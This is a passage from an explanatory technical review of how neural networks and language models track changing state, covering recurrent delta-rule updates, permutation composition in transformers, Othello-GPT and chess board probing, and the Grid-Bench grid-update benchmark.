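where S is the state, a grid of numbers, and I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing. The vector k selects which part of the state to change, v is the new content, α controls forgetting and β sets the strength of the change. Suppose that nothing is forgotten or added (α = 1 and v = 0), and that k is (1, −1)/√2 on the first two rows. With β = 2, the update exchanges the two rows exactly. With β = 1, it replaces both rows with their average, so the information about which was which is gone. The original design restricted β to values from 0 to 1. Grazzi and colleagues (2025) extended the range to 2, which allows the matrix in brackets to have a negative eigenvalue, 1 − β.

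The wider range adds almost no computation. However, each update makes only one swap, and rearranging five items can require four. A network then needs more layers or a design such as DeltaProduct, which takes more computation because it applies several updates per token. The network also can't retrieve details it has discarded from its fixed-size state, so many newer models mix recurrent layers with ordinary attention.

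*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) tests these designs on StateBench, which has four tiers of problems in which variables are set once, overwritten, increased, or swapped with each other. The researchers trained networks with 275 million parameters on sequences of 8 to 256 changes and tested them on up to 64,000. Gated DeltaNet was perfect on the first three tiers at every length, with or without the wider range. On swaps, both versions learned the training lengths, but the version with the wider range kept working up to about ten times those lengths, while the other deteriorated as soon as sequences exceeded them. The transformers did not fully learn swaps even at the training lengths.

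These results mostly agree with the theory, but a Gated DeltaNet with the wider range can in theory track swaps at any length, and the trained network did not. What a design can do in theory also depends on how the proof treats arithmetic. Grazzi and colleagues proved that networks restricted to β ≤ 1 cannot tell whether a sequence has an even length. The StateBench paper constructs such a network that can, by using rounding errors that their proof excluded.

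*Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* takes a different approach, based on the premise that a language model usually reads a single event correctly but has trouble composing several. The model, with its weights frozen, therefore only identifies what each event does. It is one part of a combination that the paper calls an exact-state layer.

### Two algorithms in trained transformers

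In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) looked at which of the methods described by the theory transformers learn. They generated a million sequences of 100 permutations of three or five items and trained small transformers, mainly Pythia-160M, to give the items' order after each permutation without a chain of thought.

Li and colleagues compared four possible algorithms, each of which should make the correct order readable at different points in the network:

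| Algorithm | How the correct order should become readable |
|---|---|
| Sequential | Each layer adds one more step |
| Parallel | All steps become readable at one fixed layer |
| Associative | Each layer doubles the number of steps covered |
| Parity-associative | Parity is readable early for all steps; the full order follows by doubling |

Parity says whether a permutation takes an even or an odd number of swaps. A network can find the parity of a whole sequence by counting the odd permutations in it, which takes only a few layers. This rules out half the possible orders, leaving 60 of the 120. (If every step is a single swap, as in the worked example, the length alone gives the parity. These models had to count because their sequences contained all kinds of permutations.)

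The probes ruled out the sequential and parallel algorithms. The share of orders that a probe could read increased roughly exponentially with depth, as pairwise combining predicts. In some models, a probe could also read parity from intermediate layers, well before it could read the order itself. In others, the probe could read parity only at the final layer or not at all.

Li and colleagues used pairs of sequences that differed only in their first permutation and therefore ended in different orders. While a model processed one sequence, they replaced its activations at a chosen layer with those from the other, from the beginning of the text up to a chosen position. If the answer switched, the replaced activations must have contained the effect of the first permutation. If the model combines permutations in pairs, this effect moves to later positions as the products grow longer. After three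 layers it is part of a product of eight permutations, so the replacement must reach about the eighth position to change the answer. As this predicts, the length of text they had to replace increased exponentially with depth.

Models that used parity showed the same pattern as plain pairwise combining when the two final orders had the same parity, but a different one when the parities differed. By the middle layers, these models had already passed the parity on separately, so replacing a moderately long stretch at that point transferred everything except the parity, and the models' answers were wrong only in parity. As further evidence, some attention heads in the parity models attended mainly to odd permutations, while no head in the other models did.

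Both kinds of model were accurate up to about the training length and then failed abruptly. The models that did not use parity generally stayed accurate on longer sequences. The parity models still got the answer's parity right at lengths where they got the order wrong. The shortcut helped them early in training, because they learned parity for the whole sequence first and the orders only later. But the method they found for the rest was more fragile.

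The order of the training examples alone could determine which algorithm a model learned. GPT-2 models split about evenly between plain pairwise combining and the parity method. Pythia models tended to use pairwise combining if they had been pretrained on text and the parity method if they had not. Training on parity first pushed even pretrained Pythia models towards the parity method.

These experiments show that a transformer can learn to combine steps in a tree, at least when it is trained on little else. The match with an algorithm is approximate, since different computations could produce the same evidence. It is also unclear whether models use either method on ordinary text. Tang and colleagues found no such layer-by-layer build-up in larger models answering questions about boxes.

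### Writing the order down after each swap

With a chain of thought, a model can work through the example one swap at a time, writing B A C D E, then B C A D E, and so on. However long the shuffle is, the model only has to carry forward the current order. *Budget-Constrained Embodied Perception* (2026) points out that one of 120 orders fits in seven bits, so a few tokens are enough to record it.

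Nye, Andreassen and colleagues introduced this idea to language models in *Show Your Work* (2021), calling it the scratchpad. They trained models to write out intermediate results before the answer, on tasks from long addition to running short programs, and the models did much better than when they answered immediately. Merrill and Sabharwal (2024) later proved that a transformer can recognize every regular language if it may write a number of tokens proportional to the length of its input. This class covers all tasks with a finite number of states, including the five-item shuffle.

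Much shorter notes would not be enough. If a model writes only about log n tokens for a shuffle of n steps, the number of different texts it could write is at most polynomial in n. A shallow circuit could check all of them in parallel and select the one in which every token is what the model would have written at that point. The model would therefore remain within TC⁰ and could not do the shuffle at every length unless the two classes are equal.

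Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved a stronger bound for a simplified transformer in which each attention head reads from a single position. Such a network needs a number of written tokens proportional to the input length, even for parity. The bound depends heavily on that simplification, because in the StateBench paper's theoretical model, where a head can average over many positions, eight layers compute parity with no written tokens. Writing the order after every swap is therefore sufficient, but theory has not settled how much a real transformer could leave out. The proofs also don't show that a trained model will write every line correctly, and errors in those lines become the main problem in procedures with thousands of steps.

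### Failures at twenty steps

The TC⁰ limit applies to networks of fixed depth given inputs of unlimited length. Five rounds of pairwise combining can handle up to 32 swaps, so they are enough for twenty. A model with 80 layers could use sixteen for each round, and the 12-layer models that Li and colleagues trained managed about a hundred permutations. If a large model fails at twenty swaps, it is more likely that it hasn't learned to combine them than that it has too few layers. If layers were the limit, adding enough for one more round should double the number of swaps at which accuracy collapses.

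The limit also applies to the hardest inputs and implies little about typical ones. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) gives the example of sequences in which nearly all the permutations leave everything in place. No shallow circuit solves every possible sequence (if the classes differ), but one can solve almost all of those that occur. For random permutations of five items, however, a shallow circuit can find the parity but must then guess, so on long sequences it is right only one time in 60.

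Failures on easier problems are the best evidence that something other than depth limits the models. On the swap tier of StateBench, Olmo 3, a pretrained transformer with 7 billion parameters, did no better than chance at any length, even on the shortest sequences, which have only eight changes. A version with Gated DeltaNet layers, which in theory can track swaps indefinitely, did no better. Even with the best of six wordings of the problem, both models reached only about 90% on variables that are simply overwritten.

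Training may explain part of the difference from Li and colleagues' results. Their models received the correct order after every step, while the StateBench transformers trained only on a sequence and its final state. Training on the intermediate orders favors learning short products first, which a network can then combine into longer ones.

Real programs include problems of both kinds. StateBench counted the steps at which changing a variable could alter a program's output, and found that the counts for samples of Python code clustered at very low and very high values. A high count does not put a program beyond TC⁰. A running total, for example, depends on every number but not on the order of the additions, and a shallow circuit can compute it.

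The strongest models in the study still had difficulty with running totals. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol and Luna did well when variables were set once or overwritten. With increments or swaps, they fell to chance as inputs reached between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. A shallow circuit can compute the increments, and the depth limit does not apply on either task when a model writes out its reasoning.

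## Othello and chess boards inferred from lists of moves

The written record of a board game usually lists the moves but not the board positions, so a reader has to replay the game from the start to find out what stands on a square. A language model that predicts the next move in such a record is also given only the moves, and researchers have used this task to test whether a network works out the board or relies on patterns in the moves. They first studied small networks trained on a single game, whose activations are easy to read and change. Later, researchers asked general-purpose models to write out a position or to play.

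### A network trained only on moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 by 8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and all trapped discs change colour. An occupied square never becomes empty again, but its disc may change colour many times.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer, to continue lists of Othello moves. Each move was one of 60 tokens, one for every square except the four in the centre, which are filled before play begins. The network received no rules, no board and no information about how the squares are arranged, such as that C4 lies directly below B4. One version was trained on championship games from a collection of about 140,000, and another on 20 million games of random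 legal moves. The network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time after training on random games, 5.17% after championship games and 93.29% before any training.

Memorized games cannot explain why the network so rarely predicts illegal moves. Black has four possible opening moves, and Li and colleagues retrained the network without the games that began with one of them, a quarter of the game tree. On ordinary test games, its top prediction was still illegal only 0.02% of the time. *Representation in large language models* (2025) uses this result to argue that the network is not a look-up table. Li and colleagues point out that some test positions may have come up in training through a different order of moves. But the network receives only moves, so it could benefit from this only if it treated different move lists that lead to the same position alike, which is a large part of tracking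 a board.

The researchers then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Always answering "empty" is right for 53% of squares. Linear probes, which only add up weighted activations, were about 80% accurate at best, while nonlinear probes, which have an extra layer of processing, were 98.3% accurate. A nonlinear probe could do some of the tracking itself, but it was only about 74% accurate on an untrained network, so most of the improvement over always answering "empty" came from what Othello-GPT had learned.

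### Changing one disc

To test whether the network uses this board, Li and colleagues altered one disc at a time in the activations. The left diagram shows the centre of the board after Black opens with C5. In the right diagram, the disc on D5 is white instead of black.

```
True position      Altered position
    3 4 5 6            3 4 5 6
B   . . . .        B   . . . .
C   . . b .        C   . . b .
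D   . b b .        D   . b w .
E   . w b .        E   . w b .
F   . . . .        F   . . . .
```

White moves next and can play C4, C6 or E6. If the disc on D5 were white, C6 would no longer be legal because a disc there would trap nothing, but B5, D3 and F5 would become legal. If the model's predictions depend on an internal board, changing D5 on that board should make it predict the second set of legal moves, even though the input still contains the same game.

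The researchers adjusted the activations at the latest move in small steps until the probe's output showed the altered disc. They repeated this at each later layer, because those layers also use information from earlier moves that the edit had not changed. The network then mostly predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, even when no legal game could have produced that board.

### Mine and yours

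Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that the network marks each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than as black or white. With these labels, linear probes got up to 99.6% of squares right, against about 75% with black and white. Earlier linear probes had used black and white labels, and their failure had suggested that the network stored the board in a complicated form.

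This coding suits the task because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players when stated in terms of one's own discs and the opponent's. It also explains why the first linear probes failed. A black disc is "mine" on Black's turns and "yours" on White's, so its colour depends on both its label and whose turn it is, and no weighted sum of the two can give the colour. A linear probe could still detect empty squares. If it identified all of them and guessed the colour of every disc, it would score about 76%, close to what both teams measured.

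The simpler description also made interventions simpler. Nanda and colleagues changed a disc's owner by adding a single vector for "mine" or "yours" to the activations at each layer. In each of 1,000 test cases, they took as many of the network's top predictions as there were legal moves on the altered board, then counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves missed. The unedited network averaged 2.72 errors per case. The earlier step-by-step method reduced this to 0.12, and the single vector reduced it to 0.10. They also erased discs by adding the vector for "empty", which left 0.02 errors per case.

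After the first layer's attention heads in the Othello network, a probe could already tell occupied squares from empty ones with 98.9% accuracy, since this requires only a list of the moves so far. Some heads attended only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's. The network also encoded which discs the latest move had flipped. With only eight layers, however, it cannot use these flips to update the board one move at a time through a game of up to 60 moves, as a program might.

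### What a successful probe proves

The probes and interventions are good evidence that Othello-GPT holds information about the board and uses it, but they don't show that it gets the whole board right. If each of the 64 squares is right 99.6% of the time and errors are independent, about 23% of boards would contain at least one mistake. The interventions changed one disc at a time, so they provide little evidence of how the network would handle larger changes.

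A probe can also score well per square by using fairly shallow information, such as which player placed a disc, which is a good clue to its current owner. The "mine or yours" probe classified 91% of squares correctly after the first of the eight layers, and *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that it also worked on an Othello-GPT with only one layer. The last few points of accuracy are the most informative because they depend on the flips.

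The researcher also supplies part of the interpretation. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) lists the conventions involved, which map each token to a square and specify how a list of moves produces a board. The same probe would fail if the activations contained nothing that corresponded to the board, so these conventions don't make the finding circular.

### Two lists, one position

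*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposed tests of coherence that do not need a probe. The tests examine which continuations a network accepts after different lists of moves. A network accepts a move if it gives that move more than a minimal probability.

In a simplified game, players drop counters into seven columns that each hold six. Colours don't matter, and play continues until the board is full. The move lists 1, 2, 1 and 1, 1, 2 both leave two counters in column 1 and one in column 2. The same continuations are therefore legal after both lists, and a network with a coherent state should accept the same ones after each. Vafa and colleagues call this property sequence compression.

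Sequence distinction is the opposite requirement, that a network tell different positions apart. Compare an empty board with one that has five counters in column 1. The next counter can go into any column on both boards, so checking one move ahead reveals no difference. But two more counters fit into column 1 only on the empty board, so a network that distinguishes the positions should accept "1, 1" there and reject it on the other board. A program that calls every column open and keeps no record of the game would get most next moves right and even pass the compression test, but it would fail the sequence distinction test.

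The version of Othello-GPT trained on random games did well on both tests, while the version trained on championship games did poorly. Random play leads to a far wider range of positions, including many that good players avoid, so a network trained on it can less often succeed by using patterns that hold only in familiar games.

Vafa and colleagues also trained transformers on turn-by-turn taxi routes through Manhattan. Nearly every turn the networks produced was possible, but none of the networks had a coherent map. The street plan the researchers reconstructed from the routes included streets that do not exist. The networks also performed poorly when forced to take detours. This matters more in practice, because travellers most need an accurate map after leaving their usual route.

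### A board made of local rules

A network that passes such tests may still compute the board differently from a conventional program, which needs only one rule for capturing discs and applies it in every direction from every square. Lin and colleagues (2024) argued that Othello-GPT has instead learned a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of rules that each cover a small part of the board. One such rule might be that if Black has just played C5, D5 was white and E5 was black, then D5 becomes black. Enough of these rules together can produce a nearly perfect board without a general rule for capturing.

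*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarizes earlier work as showing that the network first updates its board and then uses it to find legal moves. Some evidence from Nanda and colleagues does not fit this order. From about the thirtieth move, they found that the correct legal moves were increasingly often readable in an earlier layer than the complete correct board. As the board fills up, each remaining empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move, so simpler rules may be enough. The board still affected the result late in the game, when interventions on it left only 0.112 errors per case. The network apparently uses both the board and shortcuts that bypass it.

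A network can represent the board even if it computes it using local rules. But using such rules gives a reason to expect failures in unusual positions, where a rule may be missing or two rules may conflict.

More recent work has mostly strengthened the case that these models represent the board internally. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and reached up to 99% accuracy in "unsupervised grounding", which matches a network's internal features to the board without labelled examples. The models also learned similar features. The board representation is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to one network or probe, but the result does not address whether the models learned general rules. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) also treats Othello-GPT as strong evidence that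 a language model can maintain an internal state of a changing world. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) studies transitions between positions and tries to detect rule violations from the activations after the fifth layer.

### Exact positions from chess moves

Chess has six kinds of piece, and its state includes more than their positions. The right to castle depends on earlier moves, and a pawn can capture another *en passant* only immediately after the other has advanced two squares. FEN, the standard notation for a position, therefore records the pieces, the side to move, castling rights, any *en passant* square and two move counters.

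Chess moves are often written as a starting square followed by a destination, as in d3c4. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) used this kind of notation to test whether a network tracks the board, without needing a probe. When the list of moves ends with a starting square, the network has to predict a legal destination, which it cannot do reliably without information about the piece on the starting square. With enough training games, transformers learned to locate pieces and predict legal moves. Writing out the whole board is much harder. In *ChessGPT* (2023), two baseline models produced positions that scored below 10% for similarity to the correct ones.

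Karvonen (2024) extended the probing work to chess and found that a network trained on game records represented both the board and the players' skill. Skill is useful for predicting moves because weak and strong players often choose different moves from the same position.

Walker and Lyons (2026), in *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL*, trained networks on ten million human games to directly output the complete position after every half-move (a move by one side). Each position has 75 labels, 64 for the squares and 11 for everything else, and counts as correct only if all 75 are right. They compared a transformer with three recurrent networks: SLiCE, Mamba-3 and a version of Gated DeltaNet whose wider range of updates suits swaps. The networks had between one and six layers and roughly 3 to 43 million parameters.

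With two layers, the recurrent networks got between 96.6% and 99.1% of positions in human games exactly right, while the transformer got 74.4%. With six layers, all four models reached at least 99.95%. Accuracy stayed above 99.9% on positions that had not occurred in training, so the models were not simply recalling positions.

The networks did worse on games of random legal moves. Every individual move in these games had appeared in training, but the games combined them in unfamiliar ways. The games were also much longer, averaging 328 half-moves against 69 in human games, so Walker and Lyons made a second set cut to human lengths. The table gives results for the largest networks. The last column is the share of full-length games in which the network got every position right.

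| Network | Human games | Random, human length | Random, full length | Whole random games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 99.96% | 97.38% | 72.93% | 4.87% |
| SLiCE | 99.95% | 96.60% | 73.46% | 4.36% |
| Mamba-3 | 99.99% | 99.03% | 81.13% | 10.83% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 99.96% | 98.71% | 61.19% | 5.71% |

The unfamiliar positions account for a loss of one to three points, and the greater length accounts for most of the remaining loss. The four networks would look equally good if they were tested only on human games. Recurrent networks with less expressive updates also did worse on the shortened random games in nearly every comparison, by up to 22 points, although some of the networks compared also differed in size.

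The decline with length was gradual in some networks and abrupt in others:

| Half-moves played | Transformer | SLiCE | Mamba-3 | Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | 99.99% | 99.98% | 100.00% | 99.98% |
| 80–100 | 89.75% | 86.50% | 96.01% | 95.07% |
| 160–180 | 79.95% | 80.17% | 88.99% | 86.80% |
| 240–260 | 72.82% | 82.01% | 88.26% | 13.23% |
| 320–340 | 37.61% | 34.53% | 46.44% | 1.25% |
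| 400–420 | 0.04% | 14.34% | 20.74% | 0.00% |

Gated DeltaNet's collapse between 180 and 240 half-moves is more likely due to the move number than to losing track of the board. In long random games, the move number rises to values that human games rarely reach. At 240 to 260 half-moves, 98.6% of the model's labels were still right, so an average position had about one wrong label out of 75, whereas a misplaced piece usually makes two squares wrong.

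Scores for the separate parts of the state support this. Over the full random games, Gated DeltaNet had all 64 squares right in 87.4% of positions but both counters right in only 65.9%. For Mamba-3, the figures were 92.1% and 87.0%. All four networks were most reliable on castling rights, *en passant* squares and the side to move, which they got right in at least 97.5% of positions. The strict score combines two failures, losing track of pieces and failing to count beyond the range seen in training, and only the first would be likely to lead to an illegal move.

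Having to work out the board from a list of moves also seems to make it harder to choose good moves. Junkin and Nathanson (2025), in *Causal Masking on Spatial Data*, trained chess models on either lists of moves or written positions. The model trained on move lists chose the engine's best move 40% of the time, compared with about 58% and 60% for the two trained on positions. All three almost always played legal moves, though the prompts with written positions also listed the legal moves. The training games differed and each model was trained only once, so the input format may not explain the whole gap.

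### General-purpose models writing the board

In *Tracking World States with Language Models*, Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the moves of 10,000 human chess games, cut off after 5 to 50 moves, and asked for the resulting position in FEN. They argue that the usual similarity measures can be misleading. If a model leaves out only a king, 63 of 64 squares are correct, but the position makes no sense in chess.

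They instead compare the legal moves that can follow from each position. A program plays four random legal moves from the position that the model wrote and checks whether the same sequence is legal from the true position. Repeating this many times gives a precision score. Starting from the true position and checking against the written one gives recall, which reveals legal continuations that the model's version has lost. This is close to the idea behind the tests by Vafa and colleagues, but it applies to a written state and so doesn't require access to the model's probabilities.

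GPT-4o's precision fell from about 0.6 after 5 moves to 0.015 after 50. A precision of 0.6 corresponds to roughly an 88% chance that each move in the sequence is legal, and 0.015 to about 35%. Harang and colleagues also report that the probability of a legal next move stayed near one, which is hard to reconcile with the 35% figure if both refer to the written board. The new measure agreed well with text similarity for short games but hardly at all for long ones. Once a board contains many errors, counting the wrong characters reveals little about which moves it allows.

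A stronger model did much better on shorter histories. *ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025) includes three tasks that give a position from the middle of a game and ask for the exact FEN after 1 to 5, 6 to 10 or 11 to 15 half-moves. These tasks make up 300 of the 1,100 questions in the benchmark's basic-rules category. GPT-5 got 97% of that category right when it reasoned in writing. Even if all its mistakes were in these three tasks, it gave the exact position about 89% of the time. The models could write out each intermediate position, and they started from a given board, so they did not have to reconstruct the whole game.

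Some apparent failures of chess reasoning happen because the model misreads the notation for the starting position. FEN represents each row with letters for pieces and digits for runs of empty squares, so `p2bp1Np` puts the white knight, N, in the seventh column. In one example from Wen and colleagues, GPT-5 placed this knight in the sixth column, as if it had skipped the 1. Adding a plain list of pieces and their squares raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on the whole benchmark from 24.1% to 31.0% and Claude 3.5 Haiku's from 14.5% to 23.5%.

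### Playing without seeing the board

*ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could choose a legal move when they saw the board and when they had only the conversation in which the game was played. These "blindfold" conversations averaged 47 turns. In a third condition, the models again had no board but received a list of the legal moves.

| Model | Board shown | Blindfold | Blindfold, legal moves listed |
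|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 98.0% | 86.9% | 98.4% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking | 90.7% | 43.6% | 97.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.5% | 68.7% | 98.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.5% | 44.6% | 94.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.6% | 72.7% | 96.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.4% | 77.3% | 98.2% |

The first four models reason at length before they answer, and all of them lost accuracy without the board. Liu and colleagues read the responses of DeepSeek-R1 and Doubao and found that both models tried to rebuild the position but made mistakes, especially in conversations of more than 90 turns. GPT-4.1 did not get worse, but this is weak evidence that it tracked the board, because it mostly seemed to continue from the last move without rebuilding the position, and many such guesses happen to be legal.

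The last column shows that models don't fail only because they lose track of the board. DeepSeek-R1 gave no legal move in 5.3% of cases even when it only had to pick one from a list. Answers in the wrong format were common in ChessArena's full games, and some models lost so many games by forfeit that they ranked below a player that chose legal moves at random. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, so these rates are a poor guide to the best models of late 2026.

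### Illegal moves and the dispute over world models

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus takes such failures as a sign that language models lack a world model, which he defines in *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* as a persistent, stable and updatable internal representation of some part of the world. An ordinary chess program has one, because it stores the board and updates it after each move. Marcus argues that a language model can imitate the opening, which appears in many game records, but loses track of the board in the middle of the game, where most positions are new.

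The illegal moves are striking because the models can state the rules. ChatGPT correctly explained that a queen cannot jump over a knight, then made that move in a game. Mathieu Acher, a computer scientist who tested o3 at Marcus's request, got it to make an illegal move after as few as four moves. In another game, o3 illegally moved a pawn that was shielding its king from the black queen. Marcus accepts Othello-GPT as a solid case of a network with a full model of a game, but calls it the only one.

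The best reply is that an illegal move can have several causes. o3 may have moved the shielding pawn because it had no internal board, because its board had the queen on the wrong square, or because it had a correct board but didn't check whether the king was safe. Wen and colleagues found that when GPT-5 answered wrongly, it sometimes misread the position, sometimes misjudged which moves were legal, and sometimes analyzed the position soundly but made a bad final choice. In ChessArena, o3 also found a legal move 87% of the time without being shown the board, and a model with no information about the position would struggle to do that. Karvonen's probes and the networks that Walker and Lyons trained show that a network can learn to track a chess game.

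This reply does not answer Marcus's point about robustness, which a test with unusual positions supports. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked six models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to evaluate chess positions without pawns and the same positions rotated by 180 degrees. Rotation should not change the evaluation, since only pawns and castling depend on the direction of the board. Yet even the most consistent model gave evaluations within three pawns' worth of each other for only 10.6% of pairs, and the models often called the rotated position illegal. A model could track every piece correctly and still evaluate a position badly, so the inconsistent scores are only indirect evidence about tracking. The rejection of legal positions is stronger evidence, because it suggests that the models partly judge legality by how familiar a position looks.

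Much of the remaining disagreement is about what should count as a world model. Othello-GPT has one if a network only needs to represent the board and use that representation to predict moves. A stricter definition requires the representation to stay correct through any legal game. Even Mamba-3 doesn't meet that definition, though it was trained only to track the board. After 400 half-moves of random play, four out of five of its positions contain an error.

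## Grids changed by a sequence of rules

A chess test measures familiarity with chess as well as the ability to track a board. Grid-Bench, by Xu and colleagues, largely removes the effect of familiarity by using random grids and stating the rules in full in every prompt. The model must return the complete final grid, so it scores only if it reads, updates and copies correctly.

### Eight operations

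The grids have two, three or four dimensions but almost the same number of cells: 16 × 16, 6 × 6 × 7 and 4 × 4 × 4 × 4. Each cell holds a whole number, and 0 means empty. The prompt gives the grid as a list of non-empty cells, typically about half of the total, with the coordinates and value of each. The model answers in the same format.

Each history repeats one of eight operations with different settings. SET events, which write a value into a single cell, come between the repetitions. The table describes the operations and gives the number of exactly correct grids out of 96 for the two best models, over histories of 8 to 64 events.

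| Operation | Effect | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude 5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAINT | Replaces one value with another near a chosen cell | 37 | 27 |
| REFLECT | Mirrors the contents of a box | 29 | 14 |
| STENCIL | Adds the neighbours' values to each cell near a chosen one, modulo 4 | 24 | 17 |
| MIX | Applies a similar sum to occupied cells within reach of a chosen one | 24 | 15 |
| RELABEL | Gives a new value to a whole connected region of equal cells | 79 | 57 |
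| LAYER | Grows a region by one layer, or strips off its exposed cells | 17 | 11 |
| MOVE | Slides all pieces with one value until something blocks them | 41 | 31 |
| COMPRESS | Packs every line against one edge and merges equal neighbours, as in the game 2048 | 63 | 29 |

In September 2026, Xu and colleagues tested six models on 192 histories, 24 for each operation. They asked for the state after 0, 1, 8, 16, 32 and 64 events in separate requests, each starting from the original grid. The models could reason in writing, with up to 128,000 tokens for the reasoning and answer together, but had no tools. The researchers told them in the prompt to keep their deliberation concise, so the scores may understate what the models could do with longer reasoning.

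### A MOVE history worked by hand

The example below adapts one of Xu and colleagues' illustrations to a 4 by 4 grid with two pieces. Rows and columns are numbered from 0, 1s are pieces, and 2s are obstacles. The first event moves the 1s right by at most one cell. The second sets the cell in row 1, column 1 to 2. The third moves the 1s up by at most two cells.

```
Start      1s right   SET        1s up
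. . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . . .    . . . .    . 2 . .    . 2 1 .
. . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . 1 . .
1 1 . .    . 1 1 .    . 1 1 .    . . . .
```

Under the MOVE rule, the pieces nearest the leading edge go first, so the right-hand piece moves before the left-hand one and frees a cell for it. If the left-hand piece went first, it would stay in column 0 and later rise two cells there without meeting the obstacle. In the correct history, the left-hand piece rises only one cell and stops directly below the new obstacle, while the other piece rises two.

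The SET event's place in the sequence also matters. If a model applied it last, both pieces would rise two cells and the obstacle would then overwrite one of them. The resulting grid would have only one wrong cell, but a piece would be missing, so every later MOVE would go wrong.

### Accuracy after 0 to 64 events

The table gives the number of exactly correct grids out of 192.

| Model | 0 events | 1 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
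|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 192 | 183 | 145 | 87 | 57 | 25 |
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 192 | 137 | 91 | 61 | 35 | 14 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 191 | 69 | 18 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| GLM-5 | 191 | 96 | 17 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 192 | 148 | 33 | 18 | 6 | 0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 188 | 150 | 31 | 11 | 5 | 1 |

With no events, the task is to copy the starting grid, and the models did this almost perfectly, so they can handle the format and write out more than a hundred cells correctly. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy falls from 95% after one event to 45% after 16 and 13% after 64. A test with only single events would have misranked the models. Claude 5 Sonnet did worse than Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5 after one event, but after eight events it got almost three times as many grids right as they did.

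RELABEL was the easiest operation for every model. It overwrites a region's previous value, so a later event can erase an earlier mistake. Xu and colleagues also chose histories in which regions rarely merge, so a model could do well by tracking only a short list of regions and their current values. Every model scored lowest, or tied for lowest, on LAYER. Each growth or erosion depends on the exact shape the previous ones left, so nothing erases a mistake and the next event may enlarge it.

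Accuracy also depends on how many cells each event updates, at least for some operations. In an additional test on two-dimensional grids, Xu and colleagues varied this number for MIX events. After 64 events, GPT-5.6 Sol got five of eight grids right when each event updated six cells, but none when each updated 12 or 30. For PAINT, the size of the affected area had no consistent effect.

More dimensions made long histories much harder. After one event, GPT-5.6 Sol got 62, 60 and 61 of 64 grids right in two, three and four dimensions. After 16 events, it got 49, 21 and 17 right. Cells in the four-dimensional grid have six neighbours on average, compared with 3.75 in the two-dimensional grid, and their coordinates are longer. Neighbours are also further apart in the text. If a list includes every cell in order, they are 1 or 16 places apart in the two-dimensional grid and 1, 4, 16 or 64 places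 apart in the four-dimensional grid.

Some evidence suggests that this last difference matters. *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?* (2026) trained several kinds of network on grids in which each cell's next value depends on its neighbours, and attributed the transformer's particular problem to flattening the grid into a line. But those networks had to learn their rules from examples, and the differences between dimensions in Grid-Bench all occur together, so the cause remains uncertain.

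### The compounding estimate

If every event succeeded independently with GPT-5.6 Sol's one-event accuracy of 95.3%, its accuracy would fall as follows:

| Events | Estimate | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 68% | 76% |
| 16 | 46% | 45% |
| 32 | 22% | 30% |
| 64 | 5% | 13% |

The close match at 16 events is partly luck. With 192 answers, the true one-event accuracy could plausibly be from 91% to 98%, which would put the estimate for 16 events between 23% and 67%. However, using a different one-event accuracy doesn't make the formula fit. A value of 96.9% gives the observed 13% at 64 events but 60% at 16.

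The surplus at 64 events is probably mainly due to averaging easy and hard operations together. Suppose an eighth of the histories have a step accuracy of 99.4% and the rest have 94.7%. The average is 95% after one event, and after 16 events it is 48%, close to the simple estimate. After 64 events it is 11%, more than twice the estimate, and about three-quarters of the remaining successes come from the easy group.

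GPT-5.6 Sol's results have this pattern. Of its 25 correct grids after 64 events, 16 were for RELABEL and eight for COMPRESS. On the other six operations, it got one of 144 right. On PAINT, it got 22 of 24 grids right after eight events and none after 64. The formula also treats every event as equally difficult, but half the events in a COMPRESS history are SETs, which change only one cell.

The mixture would also produce a small surplus at 16 events, but GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't have one. Its accuracy fell more steeply between 8 and 16 events than before or after. Its accuracy on each step may therefore decline as the history grows, which would cancel the surplus at 16 events, but the sample is too small to establish this.

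Accuracy can also fall much further than the estimate predicts if a network has to do all the steps at once. In *Beyond Memorization* (2025), transformers trained on one-dimensional cellular automata, which are single rows of cells, predicted the next row with 95% accuracy. At that rate, they should have been about 90% accurate two steps ahead, but they reached only 40%, and less than 25% at three and four steps. The models in Grid-Bench could write down intermediate states, which probably explains why their accuracy fell much more slowly.

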